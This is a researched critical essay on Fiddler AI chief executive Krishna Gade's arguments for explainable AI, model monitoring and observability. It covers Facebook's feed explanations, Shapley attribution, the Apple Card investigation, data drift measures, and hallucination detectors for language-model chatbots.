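# Krishna Gade on AI trust, transparency and regulation

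## Who Krishna Gade is and where the argument comes from

Krishna Gade is a software engineer and the co-founder and chief executive of Fiddler AI, a California company that sells software for explaining and monitoring AI systems. Since 2018 he has argued that organisations cannot trust an AI system if they cannot explain its decisions or monitor how it behaves in use. He also argues that most companies lack the people to build the tools for this and should get them from a specialist supplier, of which Fiddler is one.

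Gade came to this view after about fifteen years of building the systems behind search engines and feeds. In an interview for the podcast Datacast, he describes graduate work at the University of Minnesota on sorting text documents into clusters, then five and a half years at Microsoft on the search engine Bing. His group there put RankNet, a small neural network that scored web pages, into production. Bing still struggled to match Google, which Gade attributes to Google having far more data on rare queries. This was an early lesson in how much a model depends on its data. At Twitter he helped rebuild search and then assembled a team to process tweets as they arrived. At Pinterest he ran data engineering, and his team built a system for testing each product change on a sample of users before releasing it to everyone. His customers in these jobs were mostly other engineers, who needed to know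 what their software was doing once it was in use.

### The News Feed and "Why am I seeing this?"

Gade then spent nearly two years as an engineering manager on Facebook's News Feed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fiddler Labs CEO Krishna Gade revamps AI models for trust and transparency* (2021). In 2012 Facebook ranked the feed with logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. An engineer can read such a formula. Gade told Datacast that within about four years the company had moved to ensembles, which combine the outputs of many models, and to deep neural networks. Employees kept asking why they were seeing a particular story, or why it was going viral. Gade told the investor Matt Turck in a 2022 interview that the usual reply was "I don't know. It's just the model."

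Executives and product managers stopped accepting that answer. Each complaint also took engineers hours of work, because the fault could lie in the data, the model or a single feature (one input to the model). Gade's team therefore built a feed debugger. Developers could use it to check whether Facebook was running an out-of-date model, whether someone had set up an experiment wrongly, whether bad data was coming in, and which features had scored high or low for a given story. An intern started the project, and it grew into a full team that sorted through complaints from colleagues and fixed the real bugs. Gade recalls that they called the work debugging and that nobody there spoke of explainability.

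This work led to "Why am I seeing this?", which gave every Facebook employee readable reasons for the posts in their own feed. Anyone who disagreed with a suggestion could file a ticket with the feed quality team. Gade says this improved the feed "for a period of time" but gives no figures. Facebook later opened the tool to the public, and Gade told Datacast it was "the industry's first high-scale explainability tool".

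Facebook's own announcement is hard to reconcile with that claim. The product manager Ramya Sethuraman (2019) presented the public version in *Why Am I Seeing This?*. Engadget (2019) dated that version to 31 March 2019, five months after Fiddler was founded. Only Facebook's staff had used the tool while Gade worked there, so it became "high-scale" after he left. Sethuraman also mentioned a related tool, "Why am I seeing this ad?", which Facebook had launched in 2014, about two years before Gade joined. It showed users how basic demographic details, interests and website visits contributed to the ads they saw.

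The tool was still probably Facebook's first public explanation of how it ranked posts. Sethuraman wrote that Facebook had never before built information about ranking directly into the app, and explaining why an ad reached someone is a different task from explaining how a model ordered hundreds of posts. Gade offers no comparison with other companies to show that the tool was also the first in the industry.

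Accounts of his part vary too. In *AI Explains AI*, on the blog of the chip maker Nvidia, Scott Martin credits Gade with having led the team that built the feature. Fiddler belongs to a start-up programme that Nvidia runs. Gade put it more modestly in AIM Research's *Unlocking AI for All*, where he said that he "contributed to tools like" it. Sethuraman and the researcher Laura Rivera presented the public version in Facebook's *More Clarity, More Control* (2019).

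The public tool also explained less than the engineers' debugger. The debugger showed how individual features had scored for one story. The public tool told users that they had, say, joined the group a post came from, then listed what generally matters most: how often they interact with a person, page or group, how often they interact with that type of post, and how popular the post is. This described the system more than it explained a particular decision. In Facebook's research, people said that transparency was not enough unless they could act on it, and the company added shortcuts for unfollowing or prioritising a source. Social Media Today reported that early feedback had delayed the launch, and doubted that many users would open the menu. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta, Facebook's parent company, was still adding to the feature that year, when it also announced 22 "system cards"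 describing its ranking systems.

This matters more to Gade's thesis than the question of who came first. Inside Facebook, an employee could follow up on an explanation by filing a ticket, which went to an engineer who could change the model. Gade tends to credit the explanation, but the ticket may have been just as important.

Gade left to start Fiddler with Amit Paka, a classmate from Minnesota and former Microsoft colleague who had already founded two companies. Paka had worked on shopping recommendations at Samsung and was struck by how little anyone understood the models behind them. The company dates its founding to October 2018. Gade told Datacast he started it because explaining complex models was a hard technical problem, a solution would do some social good, and executives who regarded AI as "black magic" would pay for it. In a podcast that Fiddler later wrote up, he said the name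 came from the founders' first feature, which let a user "fiddle" with a model's inputs and watch the output change.

### Black box, explainability, monitoring, observability

Gade's vocabulary is easiest to learn from the example he uses most, a model that decides on loans. Suppose a bank has a model trained on past loans. It uses the amount requested and the applicant's income and existing debts to estimate the probability that the applicant will fail to repay.

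Such a model is a **black box** if a person cannot tell by reading it how it gets from input to output, even if nothing about it is secret. The bank may own the model and print out every number inside it, and still not see how those numbers turn one applicant's income and debts into a refusal. Gade contrasts this with ordinary software, which a developer can read line by line.

**Explainability** covers techniques that give a person reasons for a model's output. For someone refused a loan, the reasons might be credit cards at their limit or debts that are high relative to income. A loan officer might also rerun the model with a higher salary or a smaller loan to see what would have happened.

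**Model monitoring** is the continuous measurement of a deployed model's inputs, outputs and accuracy. The bank needs it because the model doesn't adapt when conditions change. Gade's usual example is the pandemic, when people lost jobs, businesses closed, and lenders began to see applicants quite unlike those in their models' training data.

**AI observability** is the industry's name for monitoring combined with tools for finding out why a system behaved as it did. Gade told Turck a story from an engineer's LinkedIn post that shows how this differs from monitoring alone. An outside supplier, something like a credit bureau, sent a lender an amount in a format that made $20 look like $2,000. The lender's data engineers divided the figure by 100 before storing it, so the model was trained on correct values. The engineer who built the model didn't know about this step and fed it the raw figures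 once it went live. For 24 hours the lender refused nearly every application. Monitoring would have flagged the refusals, but observability tools would also have traced them to the incorrect input.

It is a good story, but an awkward one for the black-box argument, because nobody needed to understand the inside of the model to find this fault. A range check on the incoming numbers would have caught it, and would have been just as useful for a model simple enough to read.

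### What Gade has said, and in whose words

Gade's public commentary starts in the spring of 2019. On 28 March, three days before Facebook released its tool, he gave a conference talk on fairness and on creating "a culture of trust in AI". An abstract survives on his O'Reilly speaker page, *Krishna Gade*. That year he also published *AI Needs a New Developer Stack* on the company blog, his fullest early written statement. He wrote that programmers have had decades to build tools for reviewing, testing, debugging and releasing code, while people who build AI models have few equivalents. He wanted monitoring to cover a model's inputs, its running condition (speed, memory use, age), the quality of its predictions and its bias. He ended by telling interested readers that Fiddler was working on such tools. Business Insider also quoted him that year on the regulation he expected and the need for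 banks to justify refusals.

Most of what followed was podcasts and interviews. Metacast's *Krishna Gade, CEO and Founder of Fiddler, discusses the importance of AI* (2021) lists a September 2021 episode that included advice for legislators. *Fiddler Labs* is a podcast on risk monitoring from FinRegLab, a non-profit that studies technology in finance. The Turck interview came in 2022, and Gade recorded the Datacast conversation about four years after founding the company. His subjects changed with the market. He first discussed credit and fraud models, then generative AI in a July 2023 talk, which the organiser summarised in AIM Research's *When Generative AI Meets Responsible AI* (2023). By September 2026 his subject was systems of several cooperating AI agents, the topic of a session on AI Infra Summit's programme page *Krishna Gade*.

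These sources are not equally good evidence of what Gade thinks. He wrote the 2019 article himself. Turck published a transcript, edited for clarity, which is the closest of these to unrehearsed speech. Datacast gives Gade's answers in the first person but presents them as highlights, so the facts are probably reliable and the exact wording less so. Business Insider, SiliconANGLE and *Building Trust in AI* place short quotations within a reporter's prose. *Building Trust in AI* is a write-up of an episode of the business podcast Category Visionaries, whose host clearly admires the company.

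Fiddler's own summaries of Gade's appearances require the most caution. Fiddler's *The Key Role of Explainable AI in the Next Decade*, for instance, gives the host's compliment to the product ("the most mature platform I've seen") before any of Gade's arguments. The company also publishes unsigned posts, which are evidence of Fiddler's position, though its chief executive's may differ in some details.

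### The commercial interest

Gade profits if people accept his argument. Fiddler had raised $13 million by late 2019. It raised another $32 million in June 2021 (Fortune, 2021), and its total had reached $68 million by the time of the Category Visionaries episode. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike moved to buy Fiddler (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*).

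Gade is open about the link between the commentary and the sales. He told Datacast that Fiddler never worked in secret and promoted its product category "from day one", while it was still building the product, because customers would not buy from a category they had never heard of. Data scientists on the staff wrote blog posts about explainable and responsible AI. Gade did what he calls thought leadership, and often travelled to New York to win over financial firms. Fiddler also worked with Gartner, a research firm whose reports help to define software markets. The category's name has changed from explainable AI to "model performance management" to AI observability, and the 2026 conference biography uses the term "control plane".

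None of this makes the argument wrong. Facebook had no monitoring product to sell when it paid a team to build the feed debugger, and it presumably did so because its engineers were losing hours to questions they could not answer. Gade also told Turck that many early customers had already been adapting general-purpose tools such as Splunk and Datadog, and writing their own code to measure changes in their data. If that is right, the need existed before the marketing did. (On Category Visionaries he remembered the other kind of prospect, who asked why existing monitoring tools would not do. Both kinds surely existed.)

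Gade's commercial interest matters more for his choice of evidence. He says that public failures "created the category" because companies came to Fiddler afraid of being the next example. A seller of monitoring has good reason to collect failures and little reason to ask whether monitoring would have prevented them. Gade cited to Turck the losses of Zillow, a property company that had used algorithms to price houses, as a case of models gone bad, but conceded almost immediately that "we don't know what went wrong there". He also mentioned a customer that lost up to half a million dollars in potential revenue when a model drifted over a weekend. He did not name the customer, so outsiders cannot check the figure or its cause.

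Fiddler has itself made an argument about incentives against a competitor. When Google began to sell explanations for AI models in late 2019, Fiddler responded with an unsigned post titled *Explainable AI Goes Mainstream But Who Should Be Explaining?* Fiddler argued that a business that builds models should not also explain them, because customers cannot fully trust its account, and that independent third parties are therefore "crucial". The worry is reasonable, but it also applies to Fiddler, which is only partly independent because it depends on renewals from the companies whose models it explains.

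The rule also fits poorly with Gade's own history, since Facebook built both the News Feed models and the tools that explained them, and he presents those tools as a success. The two positions are consistent only if explanations serve different purposes. Engineers looking for a bug want the explanation to be right and have no reason to fool themselves, so an in-house tool is enough. A regulator or a borrower who was refused a loan has to trust someone else's explanation, so it matters who pays for it.

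## Black-box models and the case for explanations

Gade makes his case for explanations in pieces, across several interviews and a signed article. Put in order, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can read a trained model line by line, as a developer reads ordinary code.
2. People affected by a model's decisions, and people who answer for those decisions, need reasons for them.
3. Explanation techniques can supply the reasons.
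4. So nobody should trust a deployed model that lacks them.

Gade stated the first premise to Turck. He told AIM Research that people on the receiving end of a bank's model may not see why it made a prediction, which can lead to mistrust. On a podcast that Fiddler summarised, he said that in credit or recruiting a third party must be able to understand the model. He also gave the third premise there, saying that explanation techniques "can make this black box AI system transparent". He comes closest to the conclusion in ProSight's *Explainable AI*, an article for a financial-industry association, where he calls explainable AI a "foundational fix" for the risk of bias. He doesn't think it fixes everything, and told Fortune that Facebook's trouble with disinformation was "beyond technology".

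Gade states the first premise too broadly. He included decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, among the structures that people cannot interpret. Yet he told AIM Research that anyone can see which path through a simple tree led to a decision. So people can interpret some trained models, and a bank may be able to choose one.

Most of the dispute is over the third premise. An explanation justifies trust only if it correctly describes what the model did and the recipient can use it, though one that merely sounds plausible might still calm an angry customer.

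### Dividing up a refusal

Fiddler's main technique is feature attribution, which measures how much each input contributed to a single output. Fiddler says its software repeatedly changes an applicant's details and records how the predicted risk changes, then calculates each detail's contribution. These contributions are usually Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a result among the players who produced it.

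Suppose a model predicts the chance that a bank will deny someone a loan, using only income and existing debt. The prediction is 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.50 with income alone, 0.40 with debt alone, and 0.80 with both. Attribution has to divide the rise of 0.50 between the two features. Each feature's contribution depends on which one is added first, so the Shapley rule averages the contributions over every order.

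| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Debt first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | **0.30** | **0.20** |

Income gets 0.30 and debt 0.20, which together make up the whole 0.50. For any number of features, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_O\left[v(\mathrm{pre}_i(O)\cup\{i\}) - v(\mathrm{pre}_i(O))\right]$$

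where $O$ is a random order of the features, $\mathrm{pre}_i(O)$ is the set of features that come before feature $i$, and $v$ is the prediction when the model knows only the features in brackets.

No other rule meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, a feature that never changes the result gets nothing, two features that always contribute equally get equal shares, and if two games are added together, the shares add too. Exact calculation takes four predictions for two features but more than a billion for thirty, so software usually works from a sample.

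The final shares are averages, so they don't show that this model treats a low income as worse when the applicant also has debts. Income adds 0.20 on its own but 0.40 once the debt is known.

Making a prediction "with neither feature known" is harder than it sounds. A model cannot run with missing values, so the software fills them in with values from other applicants and averages the predictions. Somebody has to choose those applicants, and Merrick and Taly (2019), two researchers at Fiddler, showed in *The Explanation Game* how much the explanation depends on that choice.

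They imagined a removals company whose hiring model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of whether they can lift. In their data, 90% of applicants are men, and every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, the popular SHAP method, as they defined it, gave equal credit to being male and to lifting, 0.05 each. Knowing that someone lifts well reveals that he is a man, so lifting gets credit even though the model ignores it. A variant called KernelSHAP gave 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting, and a third method gave sex 0.50. All three methods use Shapley values, but an auditor who relied on the 0.05 figure would badly underestimate the discrimination.

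Merrick and Taly's remedy was to make the comparison explicit. They took a high-income borrower whom a model trained on data from the lender Lending Club would have rejected, with a default score of 0.28. The borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got a share of 0.00 when the borrower was compared with all applicants, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when the borrower was compared only with accepted applicants. Recently opened accounts were the largest factor in both comparisons. The second comparison is probably the one a rejected borrower cares about.

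They also recommended confidence intervals, because sampling error can be large. With 100 reference cases, they could only place the contribution of the hour of day in a bicycle-hire model between −36 and 15 rentals. This work is more cautious than most of what Gade says in interviews, although he told Datacast that understanding of how to explain complex models is "still quite limited".

### Asking what would have changed the answer

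A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. A lender can find one by rerunning the model for a refused applicant, as with the higher salary or smaller loan in Gade's example to Datacast. If the model would approve the same person for $15,000 instead of $20,000, that is a counterfactual explanation, and the applicant can act on it. (The change also has to be possible. Nobody can become ten years older by Friday.)

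Attribution differs from counterfactual explanation. A share of 0.30 for income measures how much income contributed relative to some reference group, but not how much more the applicant would have to earn. Gade tends to conflate the two, as when he told AIM Research that Fiddler uses "game-theoretic algorithms to ask counterfactual questions". Shapley methods do run the model on altered inputs, but they then average the results into one number per feature, which no longer shows the effect of any particular change.

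### The Apple Card

Gade's favourite example of a black box gone wrong is the Apple Card. Apple launched the credit card in August 2019, and Goldman Sachs made the lending decisions. That November the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that "Apple's black box algorithm" had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, as Telford (2019) reported in the Washington Post. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak then said his limit was 10 times his wife's, according to MacRumors (2019).

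Gade has used both figures. He put it at 20 times on a podcast that Fiddler wrote up, and at "almost 10 times" to Turck. Each number matches a real complaint, so the discrepancy matters little. The bigger problem is that a few households cannot show how a bank treats women in general. A Fortune reporter (2019) had a higher limit than her husband, $20,000 to his $7,500, with nearly identical credit scores.

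The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) provided better evidence. The department, which regulates banks in the state, read several thousand pages of records and interviewed complainants. It also ran a regression, a statistical comparison that holds other factors equal, on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or of neutral-looking policies that produced unequal outcomes. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The department did not publish the regression's figures, so outsiders can't check them, but it had the bank's data for the whole state, while the complainants had only their own.

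Couples who shared their finances typically had different credit profiles, though they often assumed they had the same one. In some cases only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. In the ProSight article, Gade wrote that women had received lower limits although their other inputs were the same as their husbands' or better. The complaint made the same claim, but the department's findings do not support it.

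When the department asked Goldman Sachs about each person who had complained to it, the bank could name the factors behind every decision, such as credit score, debts, income or missed payments. In that sense, the model was not a black box to the bank. But the customers had not heard these reasons. The law required the bank to explain refusals but not low limits, and a customer service agent could not tell Hansson why the two limits differed. New cardholders also had to wait six months before they could appeal. The department concluded that this lack of transparency had caused confusion the bank could have reduced.

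Goldman Sachs dropped the six-month wait within days of the complaints. In June 2020 it and Apple started a programme that gives some rejected applicants a list of steps, such as paying down a card, and a promise of approval if they complete them. Apart from the promise, this is close to a counterfactual explanation. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by the time of the report, and nearly 5,000 of them had got a card.

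The case therefore supports Gade's premise that people need reasons, and gives him a decent argument for his product. Martin describes software that lets customer service staff explain a rejection straight away, which is roughly what Hansson's agent lacked. But the case does not support the claim Gade usually draws from it, that explainability tools would have caught a biased model early, because the investigators found no bias. Gade made that claim on a podcast that Metacast dates to September 2021, six months after the report, and in 2022 he was still calling the case a "gender bias issue". Fiddler's write-up of the podcast mentions the investigation but not its result, and Gade does not seem to have responded publicly to the findings.

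His zip code example better illustrates hidden bias, in this case proxy bias. Gade told Turck that a lender may leave race out of a model but include the applicant's zip code, and because zip code correlates strongly with race, the model can still discriminate. The New York department similarly said that credit records can carry past discrimination into a new decision, even when a lender uses only financial data.

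Attribution is of limited help here. It might show that the postcode raised an applicant's predicted risk, but not that the postcode was a proxy for race. To find that out, someone has to compare outcomes across racial groups, as the department did for men and women. This comparison works even when nobody can explain the model. Gade sensibly recommends making it before deployment, including for combinations such as race and sex.

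### Why explain a model you could have read?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks banks and courts should avoid the problem altogether. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explanations of a black box "must be wrong" somewhere. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and the reader doesn't know which.

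Even an explanation that predicts the model's output well can give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so COMPAS might depend on race only through those two factors.

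This argument applies more to some techniques than others. Rudin is mainly criticizing explanations that come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A Shapley value is calculated on the model itself, and may be exactly right about what it measures. But Rudin also objects that explanations leave out too much to be useful, and that applies to the loan example above, where the shares didn't show how income and debt combined.

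Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read from the start. Rudin argues that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data is in neat columns with meaningful labels. A three-rule model using only age and past crimes matched the accuracy of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. In a project on New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and improve its predictions. In later tests on nearly 100 datasets, summarised by INSEAD (2023), researchers could use a more explainable model 70% of the time without losing accuracy.

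Gade's best answer is partly a concession. He told AIM Research that the trade-off between accuracy and explainability is "somewhat true", chiefly for images and language, and that simpler models can often do well on structured data, including in credit risk. He therefore agrees with Rudin on much of what matters for loan models, the example he talks about most.

The remaining disagreement is over images and text, where Gade has a good example. A model that looked for cancer in X-rays seemed very accurate until explanations helped its developers discover that it was picking up marks radiologists had made on the images. A readable model was probably not an option there, although Rudin thinks some image models can be made more interpretable without losing accuracy.

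### Which explanation, and is it right?

A bank that keeps its black-box model has to pick an explanation method, and the methods often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent conflicts over which features mattered most, in what order and in which direction. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered such conflicts at work. One had seen two explanations that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan denial. In 86% of the answers to a separate survey of 24 data scientists, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

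Merrick and Taly's paper contains a partial reply. Some methods disagree because they compare the applicant with different people, and a user can remove that source of disagreement by choosing the comparison deliberately. This helps with methods based on Shapley values but doesn't resolve disagreements between them and other kinds of methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), written partly at Arthur, another company that sells model monitoring, proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. That would spare analysts some trouble, but two methods can agree and still both be wrong.

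Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more damaging result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. First, the shares the method assigns to features must add up to the gap between a given output and the average output. Second, if a model adds up separate effects, each feature must get the share it would get on its own.

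Such a method may give income a large share of a loan denial even when a higher income would not help. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that one can always construct two models for which the method gives income exactly the same share, but a slightly higher income lowers the chance of denial in one and raises it in the other. This is possible because the share depends partly on how the model treats reference applicants, who may be very different from the actual applicant, while the applicant wants to know the effect of small changes to their own application. No rule based only on the attribution is therefore guaranteed to predict that effect better than a coin toss across all the models in question.

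The theorem is about the worst case. It doesn't apply to linear models, and it requires a class of models flexible enough to include such cases, as most neural networks are. Real models might not be worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the model was sensitive to the feature at all. Some cruder methods did better on simple tables of data, but every method they tried was about as good as chance on images.

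The image result casts some doubt on Gade's X-ray story, since spotting a stray mark is just the kind of task these methods failed. It doesn't refute the story, because the experiment scored individual pixels, while a person looking at a highlighted X-ray sees a whole bright patch. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also favours larger units. It proves that single-feature attribution can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and recommends giving credit to groups of features instead.

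Neither Gade nor Fiddler seems to have answered the theorem publicly, but they have a good answer. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then querying the model directly, many times. Rerunning a loan application with a higher salary does this, and so did the first feature Fiddler built. The theorem is therefore a much weaker objection to Gade's counterfactual questions than to the attribution scores.

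### Do explanations help people decide?

Even an accurate explanation does little to help a loan officer who makes the same mistakes after reading it. In experiments reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made predictions with an AI's advice, and some also saw explanations written by a language model. The explanations did not meaningfully improve accuracy. People who saw only the AI's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Those who also saw explanations relied on it more overall, and the increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

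*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports slightly better results. Explanations raised appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they did not help people catch errors. When the AI was wrong, participants overruled it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that no single form of support works everywhere and that designers should match the support to the task.

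Both experiments tested people who were deciding whether to take advice, and gave them explanations in ordinary prose rather than Shapley charts. An engineer debugging a model has more time, can rerun it, and is trying to find its mistakes. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against explanations as a safeguard for a busy loan officer than against the debugging that Gade's team did at Facebook.

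Gade has not publicly addressed this line of research. His evidence that explanations improve decisions comes from customers such as Hired, a job marketplace. He says Hired used Fiddler to fix defects in its models and to treat candidates equitably across genders and ethnicities, but he gives no before-and-after figures.

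## Monitoring, hallucination and AI agents

Gade also claims that a model can work well at launch and fail later without anyone noticing. Even a lending formula that every employee can read may go wrong if the applicants change.

Deployed models usually lose accuracy because of data drift, a difference between the data they receive and the data they were trained on. Gade told Datacast that most teams deploy a model and forget about it, and that financial firms might leave a risk model alone for more than a year. He said the pandemic disrupted every model people were developing, which is surely an exaggeration. He recalled that the accuracy of inventory models at "Instacart or someone else" had fallen from 90% to 60%.

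His other cases are just as imprecise. When he told Turck the LinkedIn story of the lender that refused nearly everyone for 24 hours, he was unsure whether the faulty figure was an income or a loan amount. The half a million dollars that a customer lost over a weekend was "potential revenue", so the figure is an estimate. These anecdotes show that such failures happen, but not how often, or how much money an alarm would have saved.

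Gade is right that models tend to go stale, though his own examples can't establish it. The evidence is better in *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (2022), for which Vela and colleagues trained four common kinds of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather. They found that quality declined with age in 91% of cases.

### A loop like cruise control

Gade's remedy is a feedback loop, which his company calls model performance management. Fiddler's *Introducing ML Model Performance Management* borrows the idea from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping machines on course. A dishwasher is an open-loop system because it runs for the set time however dirty the plates are. Cruise control is a closed-loop system because it compares the car's speed with the speed the driver chose and adjusts the engine when the car reaches a hill.

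According to Fiddler, most companies run their models without using the results to correct them. To add that feedback, a team stores the training data and logs each live input and prediction. Software compares the live data with the training data and raises an alert when they diverge. An engineer then looks for the cause and either repairs the data or retrains the model. Before a new version goes live, the team tests it on the old version's logged cases to see whether it does better.

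The comparison with cruise control makes the method sound slightly better than it is. A speedometer gives the right reading immediately, but a lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The lender wants to control accuracy but much of the time cannot measure it, so drift in the inputs, which it can measure immediately, serves as a substitute.

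Gade conceded to Datacast that closing the loop "still requires human intervention", though he hopes to automate more of it. Keeping a person involved seems wise for now. If the lender in the LinkedIn story had retrained automatically on its faulty inputs, it might have built the error into the next model. Fiddler attributes most performance problems to faults in the data pipeline, the software that collects and prepares a model's inputs, and retraining is the wrong response to those faults.

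### One drift alarm, worked through

Gade showed Turck how an alarm works, using a demonstration model with nine inputs that predicted which customers would leave a business. When the model's predictions began to drift, the software attributed 68% of the drift to one input, the number of products each customer held. Most customers in the training data had one or two products, but many new customers had three or four.

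Gade gave no shares, so suppose that 5% of customers in the training data had three or more products and that 20% do now. A common measure of such a change is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts the data into groups and compares each group's share before and after:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is group $i$'s share in the training data, $a_i$ is its share in use, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm.

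| Products held | Training | In use | Difference | Logarithm of the ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.15 | −0.172 | 0.026 |
| Three or more | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.386 | 0.208 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.234** |

The index is about 0.23. Analysts often treat anything below 0.1 as stable and anything above 0.25 as a large shift, but some set the alarm at 0.2. The same customers would therefore trigger an alert at one company and not at another. (Fiddler uses a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which raises the same question of where to draw the line.)

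Small samples can also cause false alarms. In a batch of 20 customers, 20% is four people. If the true share were still 5%, four or more would turn up by chance in about 1.6% of batches, so a monitor that checked a new batch every hour would raise a false alarm every two or three days.

With enough customers, an index of 0.23 shows that the mix has changed, but not that the model has got worse. Suppose the model is right about 90% of customers with one or two products and 60% of those with more. Its overall accuracy then falls from 88.5% to 84%. If it is equally accurate for both groups, its overall accuracy doesn't fall, but the index is still 0.23. Fiddler calls a related case "spurious drift", in which an input changes a lot but the model gives it so little weight that the output barely changes.

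The opposite failure is more dangerous. In a recession, applicants may report the same incomes and debts as before but be more likely to lose their jobs. The index stays near zero because the inputs haven't changed, but the model is wrong about who will repay. The lender can detect this only from repayment data.

The number also doesn't show what caused the change. In the demonstration, Gade broke the customers down by state and found that the change was concentrated in Hawaii, where the model was also much less accurate. He could not tell from the software whether Hawaiians had really started buying more products or whether the data was faulty, and said he would ask the business team. As in this example, a drift alarm can quickly lead an engineer to the right question, but someone who knows the business has to answer it.

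### Gade on hallucination

With language models, Gade had to deal with hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the model's sources. Drift measures do little to detect them, because a model can hallucinate on its first day in use, in reply to an ordinary question.

In a June 2023 podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *How to Catch and Fix Harmful Generative A.I. Outputs*, Gade said that people forgive a consumer chatbot for making things up, but that a bank whose analysts consult a chatbot about policy documents needs answers that are accurate and unbiased and that don't leak customers' private data. He called language models an "even bigger black box" than their predecessors. A company usually rents a model over the internet and never sees its parameters, so it can only study the inputs and outputs. This is the core of his argument that companies need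 observability to use these models safely.

At the time, Gade proposed questioning the model repeatedly before release. Fiddler had published a free tool, Fiddler Auditor, that rewords a prompt many times and counts how often the answers are wrong. He gave the example of asking which well-known soft drink lengthens human life. The right answer is that none does, but an OpenAI model answered water, red wine or orange juice when the wording changed slightly. He compared the method to a detective asking a suspect the same question in several ways.

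The comparison also shows the method's weakness, since a well-rehearsed suspect gives the same false answer every time. A model that has learned a common misconception may likewise repeat it however the question is worded. So although inconsistent answers are a good sign that a model is guessing, consistent answers are weaker evidence that it is right.

By 2024 Gade had moved on to checking models' answers in live use. In a talk reported in AIM Research's *AI Observability*, he called observability "essential to really unlock the full potential of these models". He proposed "trust models", small language models that score a larger model's output for hallucination, toxic content and other faults. In Cerebral Valley's *Fiddler is enriching AI observability for the enterprise*, he traced the idea to Bing, where people had rated search results by hand. A small model can score every answer a busy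 chatbot gives, which human raters can't do, and people can then concentrate on the answers it flags.

In both places, Gade cited Air Canada as a cautionary example. Its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Gade called this a hallucination, but it may not have been one. The passenger used the chatbot in November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the Canadian tribunal that ruled against the airline in 2024 noted that Air Canada had provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was. The case still partly supports Gade, because the airline's own web page gave the correct rule, and checking the answer against that page could have caught the mistake whatever software produced it.

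### How a monitor scores an answer, and how often it is right

A check for hallucination works best when the chatbot answers from documents. The application searches the company's files, gives the language model the most relevant passages and prompts it to answer from them. The monitor receives the question, the passages and the answer. Some monitors judge the answer as a whole, while others split it into claims and use a classifier to estimate the probability that the passages support each one.

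Suppose the passage says customers must request a discount before travel, but the answer says they can request it up to 90 days afterwards. A good classifier would give that claim a low score, perhaps 0.05. If the company's threshold is 0.5, the monitor flags the answer. If the software also blocks or replaces the answer, it acts as a guardrail, a filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can stop them.

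A high score means that the answer is faithful to the passages, but not necessarily true. If the search finds an outdated policy, a faithful answer will pass even though it is wrong.

Research on detectors gives reason for caution about their scores. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested popular detectors on summaries written by ten language models and labeled by experts. Even the best detectors were right only about half the time. Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which detectors disagreed, so the result is little guide to average performance, though companies need more help with these hard cases than with easy ones.

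In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) found a different problem. Many earlier studies had decided which answers were hallucinations by counting the words they shared with a reference answer. When Janiak and colleagues used a standard closer to human judgement, the measured performance of some established detectors fell by as much as 45.9%, and answer length alone worked about as well as some complex methods. These detectors mostly look for signs of uncertainty in the model rather than comparing an answer with documents, but the lesson about testing applies to both techniques.

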